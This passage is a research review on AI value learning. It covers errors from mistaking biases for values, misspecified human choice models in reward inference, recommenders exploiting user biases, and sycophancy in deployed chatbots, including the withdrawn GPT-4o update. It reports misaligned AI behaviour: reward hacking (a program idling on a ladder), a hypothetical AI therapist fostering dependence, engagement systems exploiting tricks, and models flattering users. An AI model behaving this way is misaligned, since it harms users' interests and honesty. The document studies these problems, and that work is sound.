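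A missing value can also survive because it is useful for something else. A commenter on *On the fragility of values*, another blog post on the subject, points out that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes this possibility, because every feature in it uses up resources that the others need.

### Nine goods and one budget

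These results concern only missing values. To compare the two errors, suppose a system divides a budget of 1 among nine goods that a person values. The benefit of each good is the natural logarithm of its share, and the person's total benefit is the sum. The best division gives each good 1/9:

9 × ln(1/9) = −19.78

The total is negative because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, but only the differences between totals matter. If the system leaves out one good, it divides the budget among the other eight and spends nothing on the ninth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the loss is unlimited.

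Now suppose the system includes all nine but adds a tenth, which reflects a bias and does the person no good. If it gives all ten equal weight, each share falls to 1/10:

9 × ln(1/10) = −20.72

The person loses about 0.95, roughly what they would lose if the system wasted a tenth of the budget. Keeping the bias is the safer error here.

The result reverses if the goods are perfect substitutes, meaning the person cares only about the total amount. Leaving out one good does no harm, because the other eight can fully replace it. But if the system gives the spurious good slightly more weight than the rest, say 1.01 instead of 1, it scores highest by spending the whole budget on that good, and the person gets nothing they value.

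The table adds a case in between, where the benefit of each good is the square root of its share.

| Benefit of each good | Best total | Total if the system omits a value | Total if the system adds a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of its share | −19.78 | No lower limit | −20.72 |
| Square root of its share | 3 | 2.83 | 2.85 |
| The share itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With square roots, the person still prefers a balanced mix but can do without any single good. Omitting a value is as bad as losing 11 percent of the budget, and adding a bias is as bad as losing 10 percent. So the asymmetry depends on how far goods can replace one another, not just on whether each good has diminishing returns.

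Armstrong discusses a similar contrast in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019). (Goodharting means pursuing an imperfect measure so hard that it stops tracking what we care about.) In his example, a robot doesn't know which of two rewards is the right one, and it has to stand in a different square to collect each. If every turn in a square is worth the same, the robot should go to the more likely square and stay there. If each turn in a square is worth even slightly less than the last, it should keep returning to both. Armstrong thinks we fear the robot's choice to pursue only one reward partly because we know our values have diminishing returns. For example, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun doesn't seem as good as one with both.

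When utility is logarithmic, the system does far less harm by undervaluing a good than by ignoring it. Counting one of the nine goods at half its proper weight lowers the person's utility by 0.18, while counting it at a hundredth lowers it by 3.56. This is a reason to give a doubtful tendency some weight, but not full weight. If we don't know whether a tenth good is a bias or a value, the best weight for it in this example is the probability that it is a value.

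### How much weight a bias carries

*On the fragility of values* includes a short argument for the second premise. Let U be what the person really values and W a mistaken extra term, which is always between 0 and 1. The best outcome for the person is y, but the system chooses x, which maximises U + W. Then

U(x) + W(x) ≥ U(y) + W(y)

U(y) − U(x) ≤ W(x) − W(y) ≤ 1

The person therefore loses at most one unit from the mistake. The post compares this with a U made of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, where U equals the lowest component. If the designers forget autonomy, the system won't try to provide it, and U is likely to be zero.

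But the same proof applies to a missing value. If autonomy adds between 0 and 1 unit to U, the person also loses at most one unit when a system ignores it. The asymmetry comes from the post's assumption that a missing value can spoil everything else while a bias can add only a little. That may be a fair comparison between autonomy and a minor superstition, but some biases are stronger than some values.

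The limit on W also has to be small compared with what else the person could get. When the nine goods were perfect substitutes, the spurious good could add as much as 1.01 to the system's score, while all the real goods together could add only 1. The proof did not rule out a total loss in that case, and the person did lose everything. The effects of several biases can also add up. If the score uses logarithms, nine biases of equal weight would take half the budget.

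### Means treated as ends

A mistake can look tiny and still be large compared with what the system can achieve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies systems that value something for its own sake when the person wants it only as a means to something else. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Alice isn't biased in either case, but an assistant that confuses the two cases makes much the same mistake as one that serves a bias, because it pursues something she doesn't value for its own sake.

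In the main example, a system spends most of its time waiting, which is worth 0. Occasionally it can take an unpleasant step, worth −1, that leads straight to a valuable goal. Then the wait begins again. If the goal is worth 100 and the wait lasts 100 turns on average, a full round takes 102 turns and yields 99, or about 0.97 per turn.

Suppose the system has learned to score the unpleasant step at 2 instead of −1. A full round would score 102 over 102 turns, or 1 per turn. Staying at the step scores 2 per turn, so the system stays there forever. The person loses 1 per turn, which is the worst possible result.

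Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example even a slight confusion of means and ends has this effect, if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. A score of 2 is small compared with 100, but the system can reach the goal so rarely that the person could never have averaged even 1 per turn, while the mistake adds 3 to the score of every turn at the step. The earlier proof still holds, because the person's loss of 1.97 per turn is below the limit of 3, but that limit is too high to protect anyone.

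*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes for a Stanford course, describes a program that made a mistake of this kind in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The program, which had learned its reward function from people's comparisons of short stretches of play, climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

This happens because people look ahead when they compare clips, and prefer one that ends near the key because they know what comes next. But the usual choice model is built as if they were judging only what happened in the clip, so the program learns that the ladder itself is rewarding. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people look ahead in this way when they compare single steps, the program will learn to score each situation by everything likely to follow from it, however much data the program has.

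They worry that a similar mistake could matter outside games. Therapists who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI therapist that had learned to value the one-minute successes could keep pursuing them and never ask the patient to resist for longer, particularly since a cured patient would stop coming. Its developers would probably notice and fix this, but the system might then get stuck on another step.

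The mistake is most dangerous when the system can rarely reach the real goal but can stay indefinitely at a step that is worse than average for the person. If Alice's assistant merely serves her too many vegetables, she is unlikely to suffer much.

### Getting round values

A commenter on *The low cost of human preference incoherence* objects that a system able to bypass our biases could bypass our preferences too. If the designers include both biases and preferences in the same goal, the system will look for the easiest way to satisfy each. It might calm a fear of terrorism with a show of security, and satisfy a wish for friends with a stream of friendly messages.

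A reply to the comment notes that the system would still be satisfying the preferences. That is reassuring only if satisfying the designers' description of each preference gives people what they want. The designers could describe values carefully and biases loosely only if they knew which were which. Incoherence isn't a reliable sign of bias, since Armstrong himself thinks many of our values contradict each other.

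Another comment describes someone who wants something sweet but mistakenly asks for a cucumber. A system that respects the request will bring a cucumber. The reply suggests that a bias is more like wanting something sweet except between 2 and 3 pm, which a shop can satisfy by stocking only sweet things and closing for that hour. Both kinds of bias exist. A hotel can satisfy guests who fear the number 13 by skipping it in its room numbers, and nobody loses anything. But a system can't both respect a worker's habit of putting off joining a pension and give them the pension. Armstrong's third premise holds for narrow exceptions like the hotel guests' fear, but not for biases that change what a person pursues.

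People seem to live with a lot of inconsistency. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, find little evidence that it harms them much, or that they fail to learn when it does. This gives Armstrong some support. But people rarely pursue one inconsistent wish with all their resources, as a powerful system might.

### Biases against other people

The biases discussed so far only waste resources that could have gone to something better. Prejudice and spite are worse because satisfying them requires someone else to lose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention antisocial preferences as a recognised difficulty for systems that aim to satisfy human preferences.

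Suppose a system divides a budget among six people, and each person's benefit is the logarithm of their share. Five of them are prejudiced against the sixth, Bob, and count any benefit to him as a loss to themselves one fifth as large. When the system adds up everyone's preferences, Bob's benefit gets a weight of 1 from Bob and −1/5 from each of the others. These weights sum to zero, so the system gives him nothing.

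Each prejudice here has only a fifth of the weight of a value, but together they cancel Bob's interests completely. This is the kind of loss that the first premise describes, so keeping a bias can have the same effect as losing a value.

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong recognises that errors matter more when two aims oppose each other than when they compete for resources. A capable system might still satisfy the prejudice with few resources, but it would have to deceive the five into believing that Bob was badly off. Armstrong's wider proposals also consider people's preferences about their own preferences, so a prejudice that someone wanted to lose might count for less.

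### Weak and strong optimisers

We have assumed that the system fully reaches its target. Suppose instead that it starts from the best division of the budget among the nine goods and moves only part of the way towards its own target. The table shows how much the person loses when benefits are logarithmic.

| How far the system moves | Loss if it omits a value | Loss if it adds a bias |
|---|---|---|
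| Halfway | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 90 percent of the way | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| All the way | Unlimited | 0.95 |

If the system gets only halfway, adding a bias does more than twice as much harm as omitting a value. Omitting a value becomes the more harmful error just after the three-quarter mark. As with the tax on soda, the first small cut to something a person values does little harm, and most of the damage comes when the system removes the last of it.

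*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that in a wide range of environments, pursuing an imperfect goal often makes things worse only past a critical point, and it proposes a method for stopping before then. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest revising the goal instead. They show that if a machine changes the world slowly and doesn't waste resources, a person can keep things improving by regularly giving it a new goal based on the features that matter most at the time. But the person has to notice what is missing and be able to change the goal, which may not be possible with a very powerful system.

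The first premise is therefore doubtful for weak optimisers. A calendar assistant that assigns no value to parties won't eliminate them from its user's life, because friends will still call and the user can complain. The third premise is doubtful too, because a weak system may not find a clever way to satisfy a bias using few resources. It is more likely to serve the bias directly, for instance by finding more parties, and deployed AI systems already do harm this way. Armstrong's argument gives little reason to think that mistaking a bias for a value is the safer error with such systems.

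For strong optimisers, the first premise is plausible when nothing else can replace the lost value and people can't restore it later. The second holds if the bias can add only a little compared with what the system can achieve elsewhere, and if satisfying it doesn't require anyone else to lose out. The third holds for narrow exceptions, though the same ability to find solutions that use few resources also threatens values that the designers described badly. The designer of a very powerful system has a good reason to keep a harmless quirk that might turn out to be a value, but Armstrong's argument doesn't justify keeping a prejudice.

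## Experiments in which an AI has the wrong model of human choice

Armstrong's argument is about what a powerful system does with a goal it already has. Researchers have also studied an earlier step, in which a program infers the goal from people's behavior. They give the program a wrong model of how people choose, show it someone's choices, and measure how far the inferred goal is from what the person wants.

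These experiments usually simulate the person. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, explain that experimenters can't choose which biases a real person has, and have no independent record of that person's values to check the AI's answer against. They can set both the biases and the values of a simulated person. But simulated people have only biases that somebody has already written down as a formula.

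### Temptation mistaken for taste

Evans and colleagues built a program that allows for temptation by dividing a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, because the delay cuts the value of the $110 to $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by $3.44 to $3.23, so the ranking flips as the money gets closer.

Two simulated diners show how this affects behaviour. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she goes in. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A program without the formula has to explain Alice's choice as a taste for doughnuts or as noise, and Beth's detour looks like a waste of time.

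Evans and colleagues judged their program by whether people agreed with it. From three episodes, the program inferred a 0.59 probability that the diner preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54 percent said the diner preferred the café, which is not a clear majority given the 7-point margin of error. People also needed some idea of Alice's tastes before they saw a bias in her choice. Those who had watched her choose the café before gave temptation the highest rating as an explanation. Those who knew nothing about her more often wrote that she preferred the doughnut shop she went to or hadn't known about a closer one.

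### Learning the bias from data

A program that allows for one bias can still go wrong if the person has a different one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and finishes late because they underestimated the work. A program that attributes everything to temptation might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

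Shah and colleagues tried to have a program learn people's biases instead of assuming them. Their simulated people moved around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. They trained a neural network on 7,000 grids with known rewards to learn how the person planned, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 other grids. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to model people as perfect planners or as noisily rational. The table shows how much of the best possible reward the person would get from a planner that used the rewards each network inferred.

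| Simulated person | Network assumes perfect planning | Network assumes noisy rationality | Network learns how the person plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 87% | 74% | 87% |
| Noisily rational | 8.5% | 91% | 91% |
| Gives in to temptation, without noise | 86% | 74% | 91% |
| Gives in to temptation, with noise | 53% | 77% | 98.5% |
| Average of all twelve kinds of person | 67% | 80% | 90% |

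Learning the bias worked best on average, but it required either grids with known rewards or an initial assumption about how people plan. When the network had no such grids but started from the assumption that people plan almost perfectly, it achieved 85 or 86 percent, depending on how the researchers trained it. Without that assumption it achieved less than 3 percent, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't reveal values.

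Shah and colleagues were disappointed overall because neural networks plan imprecisely. When the person planned perfectly, an exact planner that assumed perfect planning reached 98 percent, while the network that learned the person's biases reached 87. They conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases. That seems too pessimistic, since the exact planner averaged only 72 percent across all twelve kinds of person and failed with noisy people as badly as the network that assumed perfect planning.

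In the table, treating a noisy person as perfect does far more harm than treating a perfect planner as noisy. The first mistake lowers the result from 91 to 8.5 percent, and the second lowers it from 87 to 74. Most of the harm comes from noise. When people gave in to temptation without any noise, assuming they were perfect still gave 86 percent. Shah and colleagues suspect that this is because a person who eventually reaches the best square shows the network where it is, however strange the route.

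### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Chan and colleagues found that a program can learn more easily from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, if it has an accurate model of the bias.

One example is a driver who has to merge into a lane of traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges between the same two cars whether or not they care much about speed, so the program learns nothing about how much they care. A short-sighted driver merges if speed matters little to them, but swings off the road to overtake if it matters a lot. The driver in this experiment could have any of four sets of values. Watching the most short-sighted driver gave the program about as much information as ruling out two of the four, while watching the most far-sighted one gave it almost none.

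Random errors can help in the same way. Someone who always picks the better option will choose a party over cleaning every time, whether the party is better by one unit or by three. A noisily rational person chooses the party more often when the gap is three, so how often they stay home to clean shows how strongly they prefer parties to cleaning.

The program can use this information only if its choice model is right. In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A program that assumes noisy rationality infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one, which is a bias-as-value error. In Chan and colleagues' tests, this assumption could leave the program further from the truth than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping its initial guess.

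These results look worse than Shah and colleagues' partly because of how Chan and colleagues scored them. Their score depends on the probability that the program assigns to the person's true values, so a confident false belief scores badly even if it would lead to good actions. But Chan and colleagues found that a rough model often suffices. A program that knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality, and so did a program that confused two kinds of short-sightedness.

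### Overestimating and underestimating rationality

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, compared overestimating human rationality with underestimating it. Their program always assumed a β of 1, while the simulated people it learned from had various values of β. It therefore overestimated the rationality of people with a β below 1 and underestimated that of people with a β above 1. After five pieces of feedback, it inferred how much the person liked each colour of tile in a grid. The researchers measured regret, the reward the person would lose if the program acted on its conclusions.

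Overestimating people's rationality led to much more regret. A program that underestimated it did about as well as one that knew the true β.

Suppose a program is 90 percent sure that someone prefers cleaning to parties by one unit, and gives a 10 percent chance that they prefer parties by one unit. The person does prefer cleaning but goes to a party by mistake. The program then multiplies the odds in favour of parties by e^β.

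| Assumed β | Odds multiplied by | Confidence in cleaning after a slip | Confidence in cleaning after an evening at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 77% | 96% |
| 5 | 148 | 6% | 99.9% |

A program that assumes a β of 5 abandons a well-founded belief after a single mistake, while one that assumes a β of 1 only learns more slowly when the person chooses well. Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the person never makes mistakes, their true values remain among the best explanations of their behaviour whatever β the program assumes. But any mistaken choice becomes exponentially less probable under their true values as the assumed β grows. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't measure β to guess low.

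Overestimating people's rationality resembles the bias-as-value error, because the program treats their mistakes as evidence of what they want. Underestimating it resembles the milder form of the value-as-bias error, in which the program ignores a value without working against it. Read this way, the experiment points to the opposite conclusion from Armstrong's, because overestimating rationality is the worse error.

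The resemblance is limited, because β measures only how random people's choices are, not whether they are biased in a particular direction. Lowering β never leads a program to infer that someone with the party habit would rather stay in. Fitting β to behaviour brought no improvement for simulated people who overrated their chances of a good outcome, but it did help with some other biases. When simulated people were short-sighted and also judged an experience mainly by its best moment, regret fell from 0.37 to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for a program given the exact biases.

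Underestimating β also never makes a program correct anyone. An assistant that hides party invitations is confident that its user has a particular bias, and no program in this experiment is confident in that way. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the harm of correcting a value that was mistaken for a bias.

Setting β low, which makes a program less sure of what people want, also has drawbacks. Ghosal and colleagues found that programs that underestimated β inferred reward values further from the true ones, although they acted just as well on them. In tests where the program could choose between asking for a demonstration, a comparison or a signal to stop, a wrong β could lead it to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. A program that sets β near zero learns almost nothing from what it sees. That is harmless if it can keep watching and asking, but Armstrong worries about a system that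 acts on a large scale before anyone can tell it what it has missed.

The evidence from real people is limited. Seven volunteers steered through the same kind of grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting β to each person helped the program learn from their clumsy steering but made no difference to what it learned from their comparisons, which the volunteers found easy.

### Misjudging what a person could have done

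A choice model also has to specify which options the person had. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) consider someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The joystick is awkward, so even the person's best attempt spills some. A robot that assumes the person could have moved the arm in any way concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that in the worst case, a robot that overestimates people's abilities becomes certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them learns nothing. Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry. Jonnavittula and Losey then built a robot that compares a person's attempt only with similar or simpler movements, such as the same movement with fewer joystick inputs. When the person is moving a cup of coffee, most of these alternatives spill more, so the robot infers that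 the person was trying to keep the cup upright. In a test with ten students and three tasks, this robot came closer to what the students wanted than one that assumed they could do anything.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the opposite advice. It describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper one. A robot that thinks the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. This is an overestimate too, yet the paper recommends assuming that people had many options.

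In simulations, a person had to cross a grid containing lava, and a robot inferred their preferences from the route they took. When the robot was wrong about which routes were open to the person, it usually ended up acting the same way. But in a few cases the error was disastrous. Sometimes every available route was long and crossed lava, and the person took the least bad one. If the robot's list of possible routes contained only better ones, it concluded that the person liked long walks through lava. A longer list makes this less likely, because it will probably include a route worse than the one the person took.

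Both papers therefore support giving the robot some worse alternatives to compare with, which matters more than the length of the list. Freedman and colleagues found no general asymmetry between lists that are too long and lists that are too short. When the person's best option was on both lists, the two errors had exactly opposite effects and cancelled out on average. Robots with short lists even tended to be overconfident, contrary to Jonnavittula and Losey's proof, which assumes that the robot expects perfect choices. Freedman and colleagues' robot allowed for some noise.

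### What language models expect of people

Language models have overestimated how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o, with a large record of human decisions. The predictions were closer to expected value theory, which multiplies each prize by its probability, than to what people chose.

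People make a similar error about one another. When the models had to infer from someone's choice what that person wanted, their answers correlated strongly with people's answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models reflect how we expect others to behave rather than how people actually behave. This weakens any test that uses human judgement as its standard, including the one Evans and colleagues used for their doughnut program. It is also a reason to be cautious about Horter and colleagues' method, which uses a language model to identify human judgements that look biased.

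The models in this study date from 2024, and later ones may predict people better. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested language models' own answers, rather than their predictions about people, using experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people, while in tasks about beliefs they often gave the rational answer. A model that shows a human bias in its own answers could still fail to expect that bias in its user.

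### How accurate a choice model has to be

No choice model will ever be exactly right, and even small errors can have serious effects. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when the options vary continuously, a program can get a person's values badly wrong even if the person behaves almost exactly as its choice model predicts in every situation.

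Suppose someone dislikes parties and nearly always leaves early, as the program expects of such people. But they also have a strange attraction to staying for exactly three hours, twelve minutes and seven seconds. The quirk hardly affects their behaviour overall because it applies to such a narrow range of times. But if the program's data covers only one party, and they stayed for exactly that long, the program will infer that they love parties.

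The proof needs a quirk that coincides with the data, and Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. They also prove a more hopeful result. Let D be the average difference between how the person chooses and how the model says they would, over the situations the person gets into. (They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probabilities.) Then

expected squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × D

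The number c describes how sharply a choice counts as evidence against values that don't fit it. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.1, the error is at most 0.4. Halving D halves this limit.

This condition requires the probability of each choice to rise and fall smoothly as the person's values change, with a single peak. If making chocolate more rewarding leads someone to choose vanilla less, increasing chocolate's reward further must not lead them back to vanilla. The strange three-hour guest and some simple navigation problems break this condition. Hong and colleagues also assume that a program with the right choice model could work out the person's values, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

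In simulations of people who were short-sighted or underestimated how often they would slip, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred values. The researchers then recorded ten people playing a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that modeled them as expert pilots inferred the wrong landing spot. The program's error shrank as the researchers changed its model from an expert pilot to one closer to the real players.

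This is encouraging for anyone trying to build better models of human choice. But the limit applies to the inferred values, and Hong and colleagues note that in some environments a small error in those values would lead to a large loss. The limit also treats all departures from the model alike, so it gives no reason to prefer one of our two errors to the other.

### Using biases against people

A program with a perfect model of someone's biases could use it to help or exploit them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) illustrates this with a simulated video service that picks one video a day for each user from a thousand new ones.

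Five numbers describe how well a video suits what the user enjoys, such as its genre and characters. Another five describe the tricks it uses, such as cliffhangers, and how susceptible the user is to them. Gorman and Armstrong measure how far the video is from the user on each set of five. Call these distances R for enjoyment and P for tricks. Then

chance that the user watches to the end = e^(−R² − P²)

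value to the user of watching = 10 − 100 × R²

A value of zero means the video is as good as whatever else the user would have done with the time. Tricks keep people watching without adding to the video's value.

| System | Videos watched to the end | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything about the user and maximises completed videos | 77% | About −2.4 |
| Picks the video the user would most enjoy | 46% | About +3 |

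The first system correctly identifies which of the user's tendencies are biases. It exploits them because its designers set it to maximise completed videos, and a video finished because of a cliffhanger counts as much as one finished for its story. The result is much the same as a bias-as-value error, but the designers would have to change the goal to fix it, because a better choice model would not help.

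Gorman and Armstrong conclude that giving a system knowledge of people's biases is more dangerous than giving it knowledge of their values. A system with knowledge only of what people enjoy has to offer them something good to achieve its goal, while one with knowledge only of their biases can achieve it without giving them anything. In the simulation, systems that started with either kind of knowledge were equally good at keeping people watching, but the one that started with knowledge of what people enjoyed did them less harm.

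Much of this follows from the model's design. Enjoyment and tricks have the same number of features and affect viewing through the same formula, so knowing what people enjoy and knowing which tricks work on them had to be equally useful for keeping them watching. A real service might find one far easier to use than the other. It is also an assumption of the model that only enjoyment has value. Even the negative average depends on the choice of 10 in the formula. With 15 instead, the two averages would be about +1.5 and +5.3, since the extra 5 counts only when the user watches. Both systems would then leave people better off than if they had done something else. The gap would shrink from 5.4 to just under 4, but people would still do much better with the system that picks what they enjoy.

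Gorman and Armstrong would rather have systems learn values directly than learn biases first and then infer values from behaviour. This conflicts with the advice of Chan and colleagues to build better models of people's biases, because such models make behaviour more informative. A program can't correct for temptation without information about what tempts its user, and the same information would help it tempt them. The risk is greatest while developers are still adjusting the system's goal, because the system may learn people's biases before it has a good reason not to exploit them.

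Keeping a system from learning about people's biases is also difficult. The simulated service that started with information only about what people enjoyed made the least harmful recommendations at first. It then learned from their viewing which tricks worked on them, and the value of its recommendations fell towards −2.4.

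## Flattery, compulsive use and paternalism in deployed AI systems

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. Encouraging a user to act on impulse is a bias-as-value error if they are prone to acting rashly and wish they weren't.

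OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how a modest change could do this. Suppose 55 percent of users prefer a flattering answer to a frank one. Under the noisily rational choice model with β = 1, the flattering answer then gets a reward about 0.2 higher. If the other signals give the frank answer a 0.3 advantage, its total score is 0.1 higher. If an update halves the weight of those signals, that advantage falls to 0.15, and the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher. A model trained to give the highest-scoring answer would then flatter everyone, including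 the 45 percent who preferred frankness.

OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update before its release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, even though its written rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

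### What flattery does to people

Flattery has appeared in many models, not only in one bad update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had decided that the poster had. The models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. GPT-4o was among the models tested, so newer ones may do better.

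Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how flattery affects people in a conflict. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The table compares people whose chatbot took their side with people whose chatbot disapproved of what they had done.

| Experiment | Participants | How much more they felt in the right | How much less willing they were to make amends |
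|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% | 10% |

In the imagined conflicts, most people on the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, so there is some reason to call the extra confidence a mistake. But nobody checked who was right in the real conflicts. Some participants may have owed no apology, and a disapproving chatbot could have persuaded them to make one. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

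In the main study of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans either talked to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot about personal matters 12 times over three weeks, or had no chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. But they spent just as much time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different.

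These effects are small, and three weeks is too short to show whether they build up. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering chatbot didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict any more than one with a neutral chatbot did. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found depends on comparing flattery with disapproval.

People tend to like flattering chatbots. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering replies as better and said they were more likely to return. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one.

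Whether this preference is a bias depends on what people want from the conversation. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair". Someone who wants an impartial opinion and wrongly believes a flattering chatbot is giving them one has misunderstood their options, so their choice is a mistake even by Bernheim's demanding test. But the people who chose flattery in Ibrahim and colleagues' study mostly said the chatbot understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. If they wanted to feel understood, they may have chosen well.

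Encouragement can also help people. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected users' comments about ChatGPT. Some lost motivation when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery, while others said its validation had improved their mental health. A developer who removed all warmth to protect the first group would take something valuable from the second.

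### When more use does not mean more benefit

Companies also learn from how long people stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away.

In their model, the user has an impulsive side, which reacts to each post or video, and a thoughtful side, which considers whether it is worth staying. When an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. Let p be the probability of this happening, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness, and q the probability, after each item, that the thoughtful side still wants more. An item that the thoughtful side wants is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. For anyone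 who visits the platform,

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term on each line covers the items the user wants, and the second covers those they see after they have had enough. The table gives examples with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
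| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| As hard to stop as the user will put up with | 0.90 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell the second row from the third. If it keeps making the content more moreish as long as visits get longer, it will end up at the last row, where the user gains nothing. If it then goes one step further, the user will stop coming, because users in this model know how visits usually turn out.

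Unlike Gorman and Armstrong's simulated video service, which was designed to maximise completed videos, this platform is meant to help its users. It fails because it is built as if they stay only when staying is good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues find that making content somewhat more moreish can benefit the user if the content that is hardest to put down is also more valuable. They assume that a person's thoughtful side is right about what the person wants, which Bernheim would question.

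*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates how much social media use people would rather avoid. In a 2020 experiment, about 2,000 American adults had their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers measured. Some could set a daily limit for each app, starting the next day. Of these, 89 percent did so without being paid, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Others received $2.50 for every hour they cut. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted and 12 minutes a day less six weeks after they ended, which suggests that part of the use was habit.

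Allcott and colleagues fit an economic model to these results and estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use, an average of 48 minutes a day. A platform would therefore be wrong about almost a third of the minutes if it took them all as a sign of value, and about more than two thirds if it took them all as compulsion. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

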